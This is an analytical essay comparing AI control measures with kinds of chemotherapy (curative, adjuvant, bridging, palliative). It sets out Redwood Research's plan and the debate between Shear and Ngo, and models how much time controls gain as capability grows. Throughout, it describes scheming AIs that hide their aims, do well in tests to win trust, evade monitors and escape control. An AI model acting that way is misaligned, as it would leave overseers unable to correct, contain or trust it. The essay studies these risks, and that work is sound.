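# Chemotherapy as an analogy for AI control

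## What does it mean to compare AI control with chemotherapy?

AI control is the part of AI safety that covers measures meant to prevent unacceptable harm even if an AI system has aims its developers did not intend and tries to defeat those measures. Typical examples are having a second AI system review the first system's output, limiting which computers and accounts the first system can reach, and requiring a person to approve risky steps.

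The chemotherapy analogy is one way of judging how much AI control measures can achieve. Doctors cannot cure every cancer, and for some patients drugs can at most hold the disease back for months or years, while causing side effects. According to the analogy, control likewise holds back a growing threat from AI for a while and has drawbacks of its own, and nobody should expect it to end the threat.

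### Control, alignment and scheming

Alignment research tries to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Control research assumes that the AI may already be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and asks how to stay safe anyway. Habryka and Greenblatt (2024) drew roughly this distinction in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the nonprofit laboratory that set out the control agenda. Control keeps people safe by making the AI unable to get past the safeguards, whatever it would like to do. Greenblatt added that Redwood chose the word partly because it hints at "continued vigilance required". Developers can relax somewhat if they have good grounds to believe that a model is aligned, but not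 if they depend on control.

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the difference more exactly. On his account, an AI goes rogue when it values its best rogue option more than its best non-rogue option. Developers can try to prevent this by working on the AI's motivations, so that it would place little value on going rogue even if it were sure to succeed. They can also work on its options, for instance by making a rogue attempt likely to fail, which lowers the value the AI places on the attempt without changing its aims. Alignment is mostly work on motivations, and control is mostly work on options.

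Control researchers worry most about scheming, in which a misaligned AI deliberately hides its aims so it can pursue them later. In the talk *AI Control*, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, describes schemers as AIs that strategically pursue a long-term goal against human interests and seek power to reach it. Scheming undermines ordinary product testing, because a schemer would perform well in training and tests to gain trust. Control researchers therefore ask what a model could do if it were scheming, and judge their safeguards against that.

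How long the safeguards can hold depends on how capable the AI is. The debate distinguishes early transformative AI, the first systems able to speed up research greatly, roughly at the level of skilled humans, from superintelligence, which is far more capable than any human at almost every task. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* limits its proposal to the earlier stage. The approach "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs", but it might work for the first systems that can substantially reduce the risk from their successors, for example by accelerating safety research. Carlsmith similarly thinks that controlling options is most promising before superintelligence, and that by the time developers build superintelligence they will probably need a mature science of motivations as well. The capability threshold, the level of AI ability beyond which a given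 set of controls no longer holds, therefore lies somewhere between the two stages. Better controls raise this threshold, but no one in the debate claims to have controls that would hold at every level of capability.

### What doctors use chemotherapy for

Chemotherapy is treatment with drugs that kill dividing cells or stop them from dividing. Its best-known successes are cures. Combinations based on cisplatin, a drug introduced in the 1970s, cure most men with testicular cancer, including most of those whose disease has spread. Drug combinations, often with radiotherapy, also cure most people with Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system that used to kill nearly everyone with advanced disease.

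Doctors also give chemotherapy to people who may have no cancer left. After a surgeon removes a tumour from the breast or bowel, scans can miss a few remaining cancer cells, and chemotherapy lowers the risk of relapse. Many of these patients would have stayed well without the drugs, and some relapse despite taking them. Doctors can't tell beforehand which patients will benefit, so they offer treatment to everyone above a certain level of risk, and all who accept it bear the side effects.

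A bridging treatment holds a disease in check until doctors can give a more decisive one. For example, CAR-T therapy re-engineers a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer, and the laboratory needs several weeks to prepare them. A patient with a fast-growing lymphoma may not be able to wait that long, so doctors can use chemotherapy in the meantime. The chemotherapy doesn't have to cure the cancer, as long as it controls it until the cells are ready and leaves the patient fit enough to receive them.

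Palliative chemotherapy aims to prolong life or ease symptoms when doctors do not expect a cure. The gains can be modest. In 2011, Thierry Conroy and colleagues reported that patients with metastatic pancreatic cancer had a median survival of 11.1 months on a four-drug combination, compared with 6.8 months on the standard drug, but the combination was considerably more toxic.

"Buying time without a cure" describes palliative chemotherapy well. In a bridging treatment, it describes what the drug does but not the overall plan. It is wrong about testicular cancer, which chemotherapy can cure, and misleading about chemotherapy after surgery, where the hope is that the cancer never returns. Saying only that AI control is like chemotherapy therefore conveys very little, because the word covers both treatments that can cure and treatments that only buy time.

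Positions on control can be sorted quite easily by these medical aims, although the writers who hold them do not sort them this way. In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* (2025), the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives two reasons for control. The first is to have an extra safeguard in case models are less aligned than their developers think, which resembles giving chemotherapy after surgery even though the disease may be absent. The second is to get work out of models that developers know they cannot yet trust, above all work on alignment itself. This is a bridging argument, which Redwood also makes. Leike finds the extra safeguard convincing but the bridge much less so, because developers cannot be confident that their controls are effective without better ways to find out what a model can do. A reader who replied to the post defended the bridge but conceded that control is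 "a temporary patch" that would not make a superintelligence safe to deploy.

People who take the palliative position expect no solution and want the extra time for its own sake. Few control researchers take this position. Most would not work on control if they thought nothing better could follow it.

### Who has made the comparison

No published text appears to have introduced the comparison between chemotherapy and AI control. A few short pieces instead compare chemotherapy with some other response to AI, or cancer with AI itself.

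The closest comparison is in a comment by the LessWrong user random developer. The comment is undated, but it mentions AI agents' July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It compares chemotherapy with a pause or halt in AI development, a form of capability restraint (slowing, pausing or limiting the development of more capable AI). The commenter supports a halt but does not expect it to prevent superintelligence, or the loss of control over it, in the end. They write that a halt does not reliably prevent those outcomes "any more than chemotherapy reliably prevents death from cancer". They hope to "change the survivor curves and buy as much time as we can".

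A survival curve shows what share of a group of patients is still alive at each point in time. How quickly it falls depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a patient who is still alive dies. A treatment that lowers this rate can be worth a great deal to patients even if all of them eventually die of the disease. The commenter reasons the same way about humanity. If everyone must die either in a given year or ten years later, the later date adds 80 billion years of human life, ten for each of eight billion people.

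The commenter's pessimism rests on an argument that alignment should decay. Alignment is always approximate, the commenter writes, whether the pupil is a child, a dog or a language model, and natural selection starts easily. It needs variation, inheritance, finite resources, and rates of reproduction that depend on inherited traits. The cells of a body meet these conditions, so each is under pressure to stop cooperating and multiply. The body's defences against this weaken with age and mutation, and an animal that lives long enough will generally get cancer. An AI that learns from experience would be in a similar position, with safeguards that hold for a while. This argument is very palliative, but the comment ends with a small bridging hope. It alludes to the old story of a condemned man who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing, because a year is a long time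 and the horse might learn.

Other LessWrong discussion focuses more on cancer than on chemotherapy, comparing superintelligence to a metastatic cancer and each year of a halt to a year of life gained. Lengerich (2023), by contrast, compared broad licensing of AI to chemotherapy in order to argue against licensing.

A separate, wider analogy compares superintelligence with cancer. Its fullest statement is *Superintelligence is cancer*, a LessWrong essay by the user testingthewaters. In it, a colony of bacteria learns of a possible "super-cell", free of the normal limits on size and lifespan, that would outcompete and consume everything around it. The bacteria reason that some cell is bound to become one, so the colony is finished. But tumours have not taken over the living world, because cells that kept their limits formed bodies, and bodies with tight cooperation and internal policing spread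 across the planet. The essay concludes that people should get better at working together and stop trying to build superintelligence.

That argument is about what to build, and a reader could accept or reject it regardless of whether they think control would gain any time. The control version of the analogy depends on far fewer similarities to cancer. It requires only that the danger grows and that the treatment has drawbacks and holds the danger back without removing it.

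A medical comparison can also be used to argue for developing superintelligence. Nick Bostrom's working paper on the optimal timing for superintelligence likens developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary human mortality, which superintelligence might cure. Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, roughly one that counts only what happens to people who exist, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He compares superintelligence to the operation, whereas random developer compares it to the tumour, so the delay that prolongs life in random developer's comparison could lead to more deaths in Bostrom's. Neither metaphor gives a reason to believe the premise it starts from.

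### The analogy as an argument

The control version has no canonical text, so the following is a reconstruction. Nobody in the debate has put forward all of it.

1. Some advanced AI systems may be misaligned, and their developers may be unable to tell which.
2. Control measures can keep a misaligned system from doing unacceptable harm while its abilities stay below a capability threshold.
3. Developers keep building more capable systems, and in time one of them will pass the threshold.
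4. Control measures do not align a system, and they do not stop developers from building more capable ones.
5. Control therefore postpones the harm and leaves its cause in place.
6. A drug that holds back a cancer and leaves its cause in place is worth taking if the time gained, or what doctors can do in that time, outweighs the side effects.
7. Control resembles such a drug in the features that make this true.
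8. So control is worth having if the time gained, or what people can do in that time, outweighs its costs, and nobody should rely on it as a cure.

Medicine first appears in the sixth line. The claim that control only postpones the harm rests on claims about AI, and people who have never thought about chemotherapy believe it. Habryka, for example, said in the dialogue with Greenblatt that control schemes will by default fail at some point as AIs become more competent, unless people use the controlled AIs to change the situation. The principle that a measure should do more good than harm doesn't depend on medicine either. The comparison is useful only if it adds something more specific from medicine, such as an expectation that the treatment will stop working, or a habit of deciding beforehand when to stop giving it.

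People who accept the other premises about AI may still dispute the third and fourth. The third, that development continues, is a prediction about companies and governments, and an effective international halt would make it false. The fourth is true of control measures alone, but Redwood plans to use controlled AIs for safety research, which might produce better alignment. Catching a scheming model could also help, as a warning shot (a harmful but survivable AI incident that could prompt a stronger response) or by showing researchers what they are dealing with before any harm occurs. Greenblatt expected catching one to be useful, but Habryka doubted that it would lead to drastic regulation or make the AIs easier to use safely.

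The analogy also requires matching each part of chemotherapy to something in AI control. The tumour is the hardest to match, since it could stand for one misaligned model or the whole course of AI development.

| In chemotherapy | If the tumour is one model | If the tumour is the course of AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The developer, and the people whom the model could harm | Humanity |
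| Growth | The model gains access, copies or influence | Each generation of models is more capable than the last |
| Drug | Monitoring and restrictions on that model | Control measures across developers and generations |
| Side effects | The model is slower, dearer and less useful | The same costs, and effort that might have gone into alignment |
| Resistance | The model gets better at avoiding detection | Later models defeat controls that held earlier ones |
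| Cure | Developers retrain, replace or delete the model | A reliable way to align superintelligence, or a lasting halt |

If the tumour stands for a single model, the analogy fits control measures closely, since they act on particular models. But this reading makes the disease look too easy to treat. Developers who catch a misaligned model before it escapes can switch it off, which doctors cannot do with a tumour. The model's abilities also stay much the same from day to day, at least while its developers do not train it further, so there is little growth for a treatment to slow.

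If the tumour is AI development as a whole, then it does grow, and the idea that a cure is far off makes sense. This reading also fits what random developer wrote. But control does not act on this tumour. A drug shrinks a cancer or slows its growth, whereas monitoring a model does nothing to slow the design of the next one, and a well-monitored model may even help with it. A halt would act on the growth directly, so chemotherapy is a better comparison for a halt than for control. For control to fit, its advocates must say that it lowers the danger from each generation of models while the generations become more capable. That claim is coherent, but it makes control closer to managing the symptoms of a growing cancer than to slowing the cancer down.

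Chemotherapy and AI controls can both stop working, but for different reasons. A tumour becomes resistant when it stops responding to a drug, usually because the cells that survive treatment multiply. A more capable AI model may defeat old controls because its developers used more computing power, even if it doesn't descend from any model that survived those controls.

The cure is the part of the analogy that fits worst. In Redwood's plan, the controlled AIs do much of the work of finding it, whereas tumours don't help oncologists do research. Chemotherapy therefore offers no guidance on how far to trust the AIs' results. The analogy also doesn't help answer John Wentworth's objection in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that an early AI's output may look like a solution to aligning superintelligence without being one, even if the AI is not scheming.

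### When an analogy supports a conclusion

An argument from analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with a less familiar one, the target. Because the two share some features, the arguer concludes that the target probably has a further feature of the source. The number of shared features is a poor measure of the argument's strength. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that other planets had inhabitants because, like the Earth, they circle the sun and get their light from it, and several rotate and have moons. These similarities are real, but hardly any of them explain why the Earth has life.

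Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), distinguished two kinds of relation that such arguments conflate. Horizontal relations are similarities between the source and the target, such as the similarity between a tumour's growth and the growth of AI capabilities. Vertical relations connect features within each case, as when a drug's effect on dividing cells causes a patient to live longer. Hesse required that the vertical relations be causal and that the target not be known to lack anything essential to the causal explanation in the source. Under a related test in Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the arguer must first state explicitly how the features of the source produce the result, and then show that there is no strong reason to think the same connection fails in the target.

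Of the existing uses of the comparison, random developer's comes closest to meeting this standard because it names a mechanism. If natural selection explains why the body's controls on its cells eventually fail, and the same conditions hold for AI systems, then we have a reason to expect controls on AI to fail too. As random developer acknowledges, those conditions hold only weakly at present. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, and one generation passes things on to the next only slowly, through developers' choices. Selection would speed up if models became much better at leaving information for later runs, or if they could keep learning while in use. The strength of the analogy therefore depends on a forecast about how AI systems will develop.

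What the comparison implies about control depends on which kind of chemotherapy the speaker has in mind. Palliative chemotherapy prolongs life because the drug slows a process that would otherwise kill the patient sooner, and because it does less damage than it prevents. Its counterpart would be control measures that lower the hazard rate by more than any new risks they create raise it. An oncologist can cite trials that compare patients who received the drug with patients who did not. No such comparison is possible for humanity as a whole, so the evidence for control has to come from tests on individual models and from reasoning about what future models could do.

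A bridging treatment also needs a decisive therapy to arrive before the bridging treatment stops working. A doctor who gives chemotherapy before CAR-T knows that CAR-T exists, roughly how often it works, and which week the cells should come back from the laboratory. Nobody yet knows whether a method for aligning superintelligence exists, how often it would work, or when it would be ready.

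## How can control buy time against systems that keep improving?

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes capability restraint from safety progress, which is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Control measures contribute to safety progress but do not slow AI progress.

Control can gain time by raising the level of capability a misaligned model needs to cause a catastrophe. The time gained is however long developers take to get from the level that would be enough without any precautions to the level needed with good controls in place. That could be several years, but if a single new model takes them past both levels, the controls gain no time.

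### How far Redwood expects control to reach

Redwood Research defines three properties that a model can have. A very dangerous model could cause an existential catastrophe if nobody took countermeasures. A transformatively useful model could substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, probably by greatly speeding up research, perhaps thirtyfold. An uncontrollable model is so good at evading controls, or at sabotaging tests of them, that controlling it is not feasible. Redwood expects companies to build models that are both very dangerous and transformatively useful before they build uncontrollable ones, and it intends control for those earlier models.

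Control has an upper limit because it relies on what Redwood calls trusted labour to check the strongest models' work. Trusted labour consists of humans and weaker AIs that developers are confident are not scheming. As the strongest models pull further ahead, these checkers lose the ability to tell whether the models' work is safe. Developers could compensate for a while with heavier restrictions, but these would eventually make the models too inefficient to be worth using. The limit therefore depends partly on how much usefulness developers are willing to give up, and also on what a model is good at. Being far better than any human at Go poses no danger, but Redwood thinks controls would probably fail against a model with a comparable lead in hacking or persuasion.

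Redwood's belief that the first transformatively useful models will still be controllable rests largely on judgement. In a post first published in January 2024, Redwood says that this belief is hard to justify briefly and that its optimism comes mostly from thinking through many different cases. Developers can test their controls by having a team search for ways a model could defeat them, but the team may miss something. If such tests put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, Redwood would therefore estimate the real chance at more like 5% to 20%.

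The supply of trusted AIs is also uncertain. In 2024 Redwood was willing to have GPT-4 check stronger models because GPT-4 was too weak to scheme. Redwood now warns on its web page *AI Control* that verifying that models are trustworthy will get harder as they improve at strategic reasoning and at noticing tests. If developers can trust only weak models, the checkers will fall further behind the models they check, and the threshold will be hard to raise.

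Shlegeris has since broadened the claim slightly, writing in reply to *The Case Against AI Control Research* that control techniques probably also reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, "whatever that means". This is compatible with Redwood's original claim, because controls that cannot make a model safe may still make a successful attack less likely. But it means that the threshold is a simplification, since risk rises over a range of capability and controls can still be worth having some way into that range.

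Redwood also estimated the time between the first transformatively useful AI and the first uncontrollable one. It thought this interval could easily be too short, perhaps six months or a year, if developers advance capabilities as fast as possible. It thought several years was plausible if developers hold off on building uncontrollable AI, but most of that time would come from their restraint.

### How much time a higher threshold gains

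The gain depends on how much extra capability the controls can tolerate and on how fast capability grows. Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months, and that the controls hold until models are *k* times as capable as the level at which they would otherwise have become dangerous. Getting from the old threshold to the new one takes log₂(*k*) doublings, so:

time gained = *d* × log₂(*k*) months

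If *k* is 4, capability must double twice to reach the new threshold. The controls gain 12 months if capability doubles every six months, but the same controls gain only 4 months if it doubles every two. Stronger controls also bring diminishing returns, because the time gained grows with the logarithm of *k*. To gain twice as much time, developers would need controls that tolerate 16 times more capability instead of 4.

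The same formula describes a simple course of chemotherapy, though no one in the debate over control seems to have noted this. If a drug kills three quarters of a tumour's cells and the survivors then grow as before, the tumour needs two doublings to regain its old size. In animal experiments, cancer researchers use this delay to estimate how many cells a drug killed. Many chemotherapy drugs attack dividing cells, so fast-growing tumours are often more sensitive to them, which partly offsets their faster regrowth, but there is no general reason to expect controls to work better when AI progress is faster.

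The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Suppose instead that the first takes six months and each later one takes four fifths as long as the one before. Controls that tolerate 4 times more capability then gain 10.8 months instead of 12, and controls that tolerate 16 times more gain just under 18 instead of 24. Even perfect controls could not gain more than 30 months, because the doubling times never add up to more than that. Real growth could not continue like that forever, but even a short period of it would mean that very strong controls gain little more time than moderately strong ones.

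This is only an illustration, because measured capability is not a single number. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. The index scores cannot simply replace *k* either. The research group Epoch AI sets the scale for a mathematics index of this kind by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026), so a model with twice as many points as another is not twice as capable in any useful sense.

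The ability that matters for control is getting past a particular set of safeguards. It combines several skills, and a new model may improve greatly in one of them while its average score hardly changes. To know how much time they have gained, developers would need to measure those skills directly.

### "You just lose eventually"

Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, called control a bad way to solve the problem. He said it sets developers against an ever more powerful and sophisticated enemy, and "if the process continues you just lose eventually".

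Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, replied to him on Twitter with two reasons to like control. It complements alignment, and people can improve it step by step, starting with arrangements that would hold a human-level AI and working up to ones that would hold a slightly superhuman AI. More capable AIs could help by finding more and more of the vulnerabilities in developers' code, and might eventually write provably secure code. Ngo admitted that this would not be a perfect guarantee, but thought it would help a great deal if it came before AI got really dangerous.

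Ngo also wanted people to try to raise the level of general intelligence at which doom occurs. He objected to judging each contribution by its effect on the overall probability of doom, because that depends on how everyone else responds. If someone makes their servers 10% more secure, he suggested, an AI might need to be 1% more intelligent to escape. As for what happens after that, he said no individual has to solve the whole problem. Thousands of people can each raise the level slightly, and together they buy time for automated alignment research, governance and other work.

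Shear's objection is correct if AI capability grows without limit and controls do not keep up, and Redwood agrees that control won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs. But his argument doesn't establish how long "eventually" is, and it depends on the contest between AI and controls continuing. If people used the time gained through control to find a lasting solution or to stop development, they would not have to win that contest forever.

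Ngo's reply shows that a measure can be useful without being a complete solution, but not that the total gain would be large. Taken literally, his figures imply that a 1% higher threshold gains less than three days if capability doubles every six months, and less than one day if it doubles every two months. A hundred such improvements, each building on the last, would gain almost nine months in the first case and almost three in the second.

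Even this assumes that the improvements add up, which they do only if a misaligned AI would have to overcome all of them. An AI needs only one route past the safeguards, so the least protected route sets the threshold. More secure servers don't raise it if the AI could persuade an employee to help, and thousands of people working separately may improve the protection of other routes instead. Ngo's example of provably secure code is more promising because it would completely block one kind of attack, even by a more capable attacker, although the other routes would remain.

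The disagreement is partly about how fast models improve and how fast controls do. Suppose that the controls can initially withstand models 4 times as capable as present ones, and that developers then double this limit every 12 months. The table compares how long these controls last with how long they would last without improvement.

| Capability doubles every | Controls stay the same | Controls improve, doubling every 12 months |
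|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 34 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 3.5 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 5 months |

The controls would never fail if they improved as fast as the models, and Shear would be wrong. If they improve more slowly, they will eventually fail, as he says, but that may take a long time. Steady improvement in the controls delays their failure by 20 months when capability doubles every seven months, but by only about one month when it doubles every two months. Ngo's argument is therefore much stronger if AI progress is fairly slow.

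### Why the same controls may buy less time than before

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how quickly their "time horizon" grows. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but for models released in 2024 and 2025 they have doubled about every three and a half months. If controls could tolerate a fourfold increase in time horizon, they would gain 14 months at the old rate and about 7 at the new one.

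The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the faster rate, that factor corresponds to about four months of progress. Developers might therefore estimate fairly well how much time a set of controls gains, but still misjudge by about four months when that time runs out.

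Evidence from late 2026 points to a sharper change. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it does so, and perplexity expresses the same thing on a different scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal figures and proposed that developers use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. METR's analysis of those figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), covered 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. It fitted two straight lines to the results, with the logarithm of perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

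Suppose, for illustration, that a set of controls would keep working until this figure had fallen by another 0.05. That would take 27 months at the old rate and less than 4 months at the new one.

But nobody knows how to set such a limit in practice, because nobody knows which dangerous abilities come with which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, made a similar point about OpenAI's graph, saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear where on its scale (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The past record also gives reason not to treat loss as a measure of danger. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models became far more capable through later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*,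 notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. The old rate of 0.022 a year therefore understates how fast models were improving before 2026, and the sevenfold ratio probably exaggerates how much faster they are improving now.

Part of the change may also be temporary. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep fall is mostly catching up and may not last. Controls would still have less margin than before, because the models would be closer to the threshold, but each improvement in controls would gain about as much time as it used to. If the faster rate is permanent, each future improvement will gain less time.

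Broader measures of capability give little support to a sevenfold acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, describes a METR research note of 5 December on why OpenAI's perplexity data break from trend when two indexes of capability do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning. Epoch AI's April report found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, with a trend two to three times faster for models trained to reason at length. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, and the other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers.

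More recent figures suggest that Anthropic's progress has also roughly doubled in speed. METR estimated that progress on the company's own capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), though METR was unsure of the cause. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist argued that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so about a year later, perhaps for the same reason. On this account, the two speed-ups don't compound, so the frontier is not moving at four times its original speed.

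A twofold or threefold acceleration is thus easier to defend than a sevenfold one. It would still reduce the time gained by a given set of controls to a half or a third, at least if the skills needed to defeat them improve as fast as skills in programming and mathematics. Redwood's estimate of six months to a year doesn't have to be reduced in this way, because Redwood already assumed that companies would develop AI as fast as they could.

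The threshold may also be further away than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. The forecasts overstated the length of task that models could reliably complete by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Between June and October, that length also grew much more slowly at OpenAI than forecast. This is good evidence about ordinary research work, which is messier than a benchmark, but weaker evidence about control, because breaking into a computer system may be more like a benchmark task than a research project.

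Better measurements may not settle the matter soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure. Some experts also think very little time may be left. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the head of the Alignment Research Center gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. In that case AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence in months, and developers would have to replace controls designed for the start of that range almost as soon as they had tested them.

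## What is a delay worth if no cure is expected?

A few extra months or years of safety may be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on what people expect to happen afterwards. The chemotherapy analogy obscures this because it conflates three claims: that control cannot cure, that no cure will come from elsewhere, and that a delay is valuable in itself.

Hardly anyone thinks control can be a cure, since Redwood's own proposal covers only early transformative AI. The claim that no cure will come from elsewhere is much stronger, because it rules out a cure from either alignment research or politics. Most people who ask for more time reject it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted "the option to buy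 time" so that people could address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down so that the world is ready. Both groups are asking for capability restraint rather than control, but they want a delay for the same reason doctors use a bridging treatment, which is to gain time for something else to work.

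Whether a delay is valuable in itself is another separate question. Whether or not they expect a cure, people can value the extra years or think they hardly matter. The LessWrong commenter "random developer" comes closest to accepting all three claims, although the comment is about a halt.

### A race between a solution and a catastrophe

A simple model shows how much depends on whether a cure is possible. Suppose that catastrophe has a constant hazard rate *h*, and that a lasting solution, which would end the danger for good, arrives at a constant rate *c*. Whichever comes first decides the outcome. In any short interval the chances of the two events are in the ratio *c* to *h*, so:

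chance that the solution comes first = *c* / (*c* + *h*)

The average wait until one of them happens is 1/(*c* + *h*) years. The table shows what happens when controls halve a hazard of 20% a year.

| Rate of solution (*c*) | Hazard rate (*h*) | Chance that the solution comes first | Average wait for either event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 20% a year | 33% | 3.3 years |
| 10% a year | 10% a year | 50% | 5 years |
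| 1% a year | 20% a year | 5% | 4.8 years |
| 1% a year | 10% a year | 9% | 9.1 years |
| 0 | 20% a year | 0 | 5 years |
| 0 | 10% a year | 0 | 10 years |

When *c* is 10%, halving the hazard raises the chance of a good outcome from one third to one half. When *c* is zero, halving the hazard doubles the expected time to catastrophe from 5 to 10 years, but catastrophe is still certain eventually. The same controls can therefore be part of a cure or purely palliative, depending on *c*, which is independent of how good the controls are.

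Halving the hazard adds at most about 17 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, reaching that maximum only when *c* is around 70% of *h*. The gain is small if a solution is already very likely to come first, because there is little room for improvement, or if it is very unlikely to, because doubling a small chance still leaves it small. Only the ratio of the two rates affects the final outcome, so doubling *c* would do as much good as halving *h*. If control halved the hazard but also made a solution arrive half as fast, people would wait twice as long for the same odds.

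The model treats the danger from AI as a state risk, which accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* contrasts this with a transition risk, which people run once, when they take a particular step. State risk is a reasonable description of a period in which companies use possibly misaligned AIs every day, but a poor description of a single decision to launch a superintelligence that has a fixed chance of going wrong. Postponing that launch lowers the risk only if people use the time to make it safer.

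### When the danger keeps growing

Assuming a constant hazard probably makes control look better than it is, because models are becoming more capable. Suppose instead that the hazard doubles every *d* months. Controls that halve it then reduce it at every moment to what it would have been *d* months earlier without them, so they only delay the whole hazard curve by *d* months.

Ordinary ageing works in much the same way. An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so a drug that halved the risk at every age would add about eight years to a life rather than double its length.

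Halving the hazard adds much less time if the hazard is growing. If it stays at 20% a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50% after about 3.5 years, and halving the hazard delays that point by another 3.5 years. If the hazard starts at 20% a year but doubles every six months, the chance reaches 50% after about 15 months, and halving the hazard adds only about 5 months. If it doubles every two months, halving it adds less than 2 months.

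A growing hazard also leaves less time for a solution to arrive. With *c* at 10% a year and a hazard that doubles every six months, halving the hazard raises the chance of a good outcome from about 12% to about 15%. Redwood's plan could avoid this problem because it relies on the more capable AIs to speed up safety research. If *c* doubled as often as *h*, their ratio would stay the same, and halving the hazard would again raise the chance from one third to one half. So rapid AI progress makes control useless in the long run only if safety research fails to keep up.

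Recent estimates suggest how short a delay can be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this proposal using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment delayed it by 37 days. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since research continues meanwhile.

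These are forms of capability restraint, but the same arithmetic applies to time gained through control. The chance that a solution arrives during a short delay is roughly *c* times the length of the delay. If *c* is 10% a year, a 126-day delay adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of a solution, and a three-day delay adds less than a tenth of a point.

People who want more time also disagree about *c*. Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. If so, *c* is close to zero for the first few years, and a short delay gains little except the time itself.

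### What palliative chemotherapy achieves

Oncologists can measure how much time a treatment gains when it does not cure. *Chemotherapy in addition to supportive care improves survival* (NSCLC Meta-Analyses Collaborative Group, 2008) pooled the records of 2,714 people with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer, from 16 randomised trials. The trials compared supportive care alone, which relieves symptoms, with supportive care plus chemotherapy. After a year, 29% of the patients assigned chemotherapy were alive, compared with 20% of the others. A later version of the analysis, *Chemotherapy and supportive care versus supportive care alone* (Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Collaborative Group, 2010), put median survival at 6 months with chemotherapy and 4.5 months without it. More than 90% of patients in each group had died by the end of follow-up.

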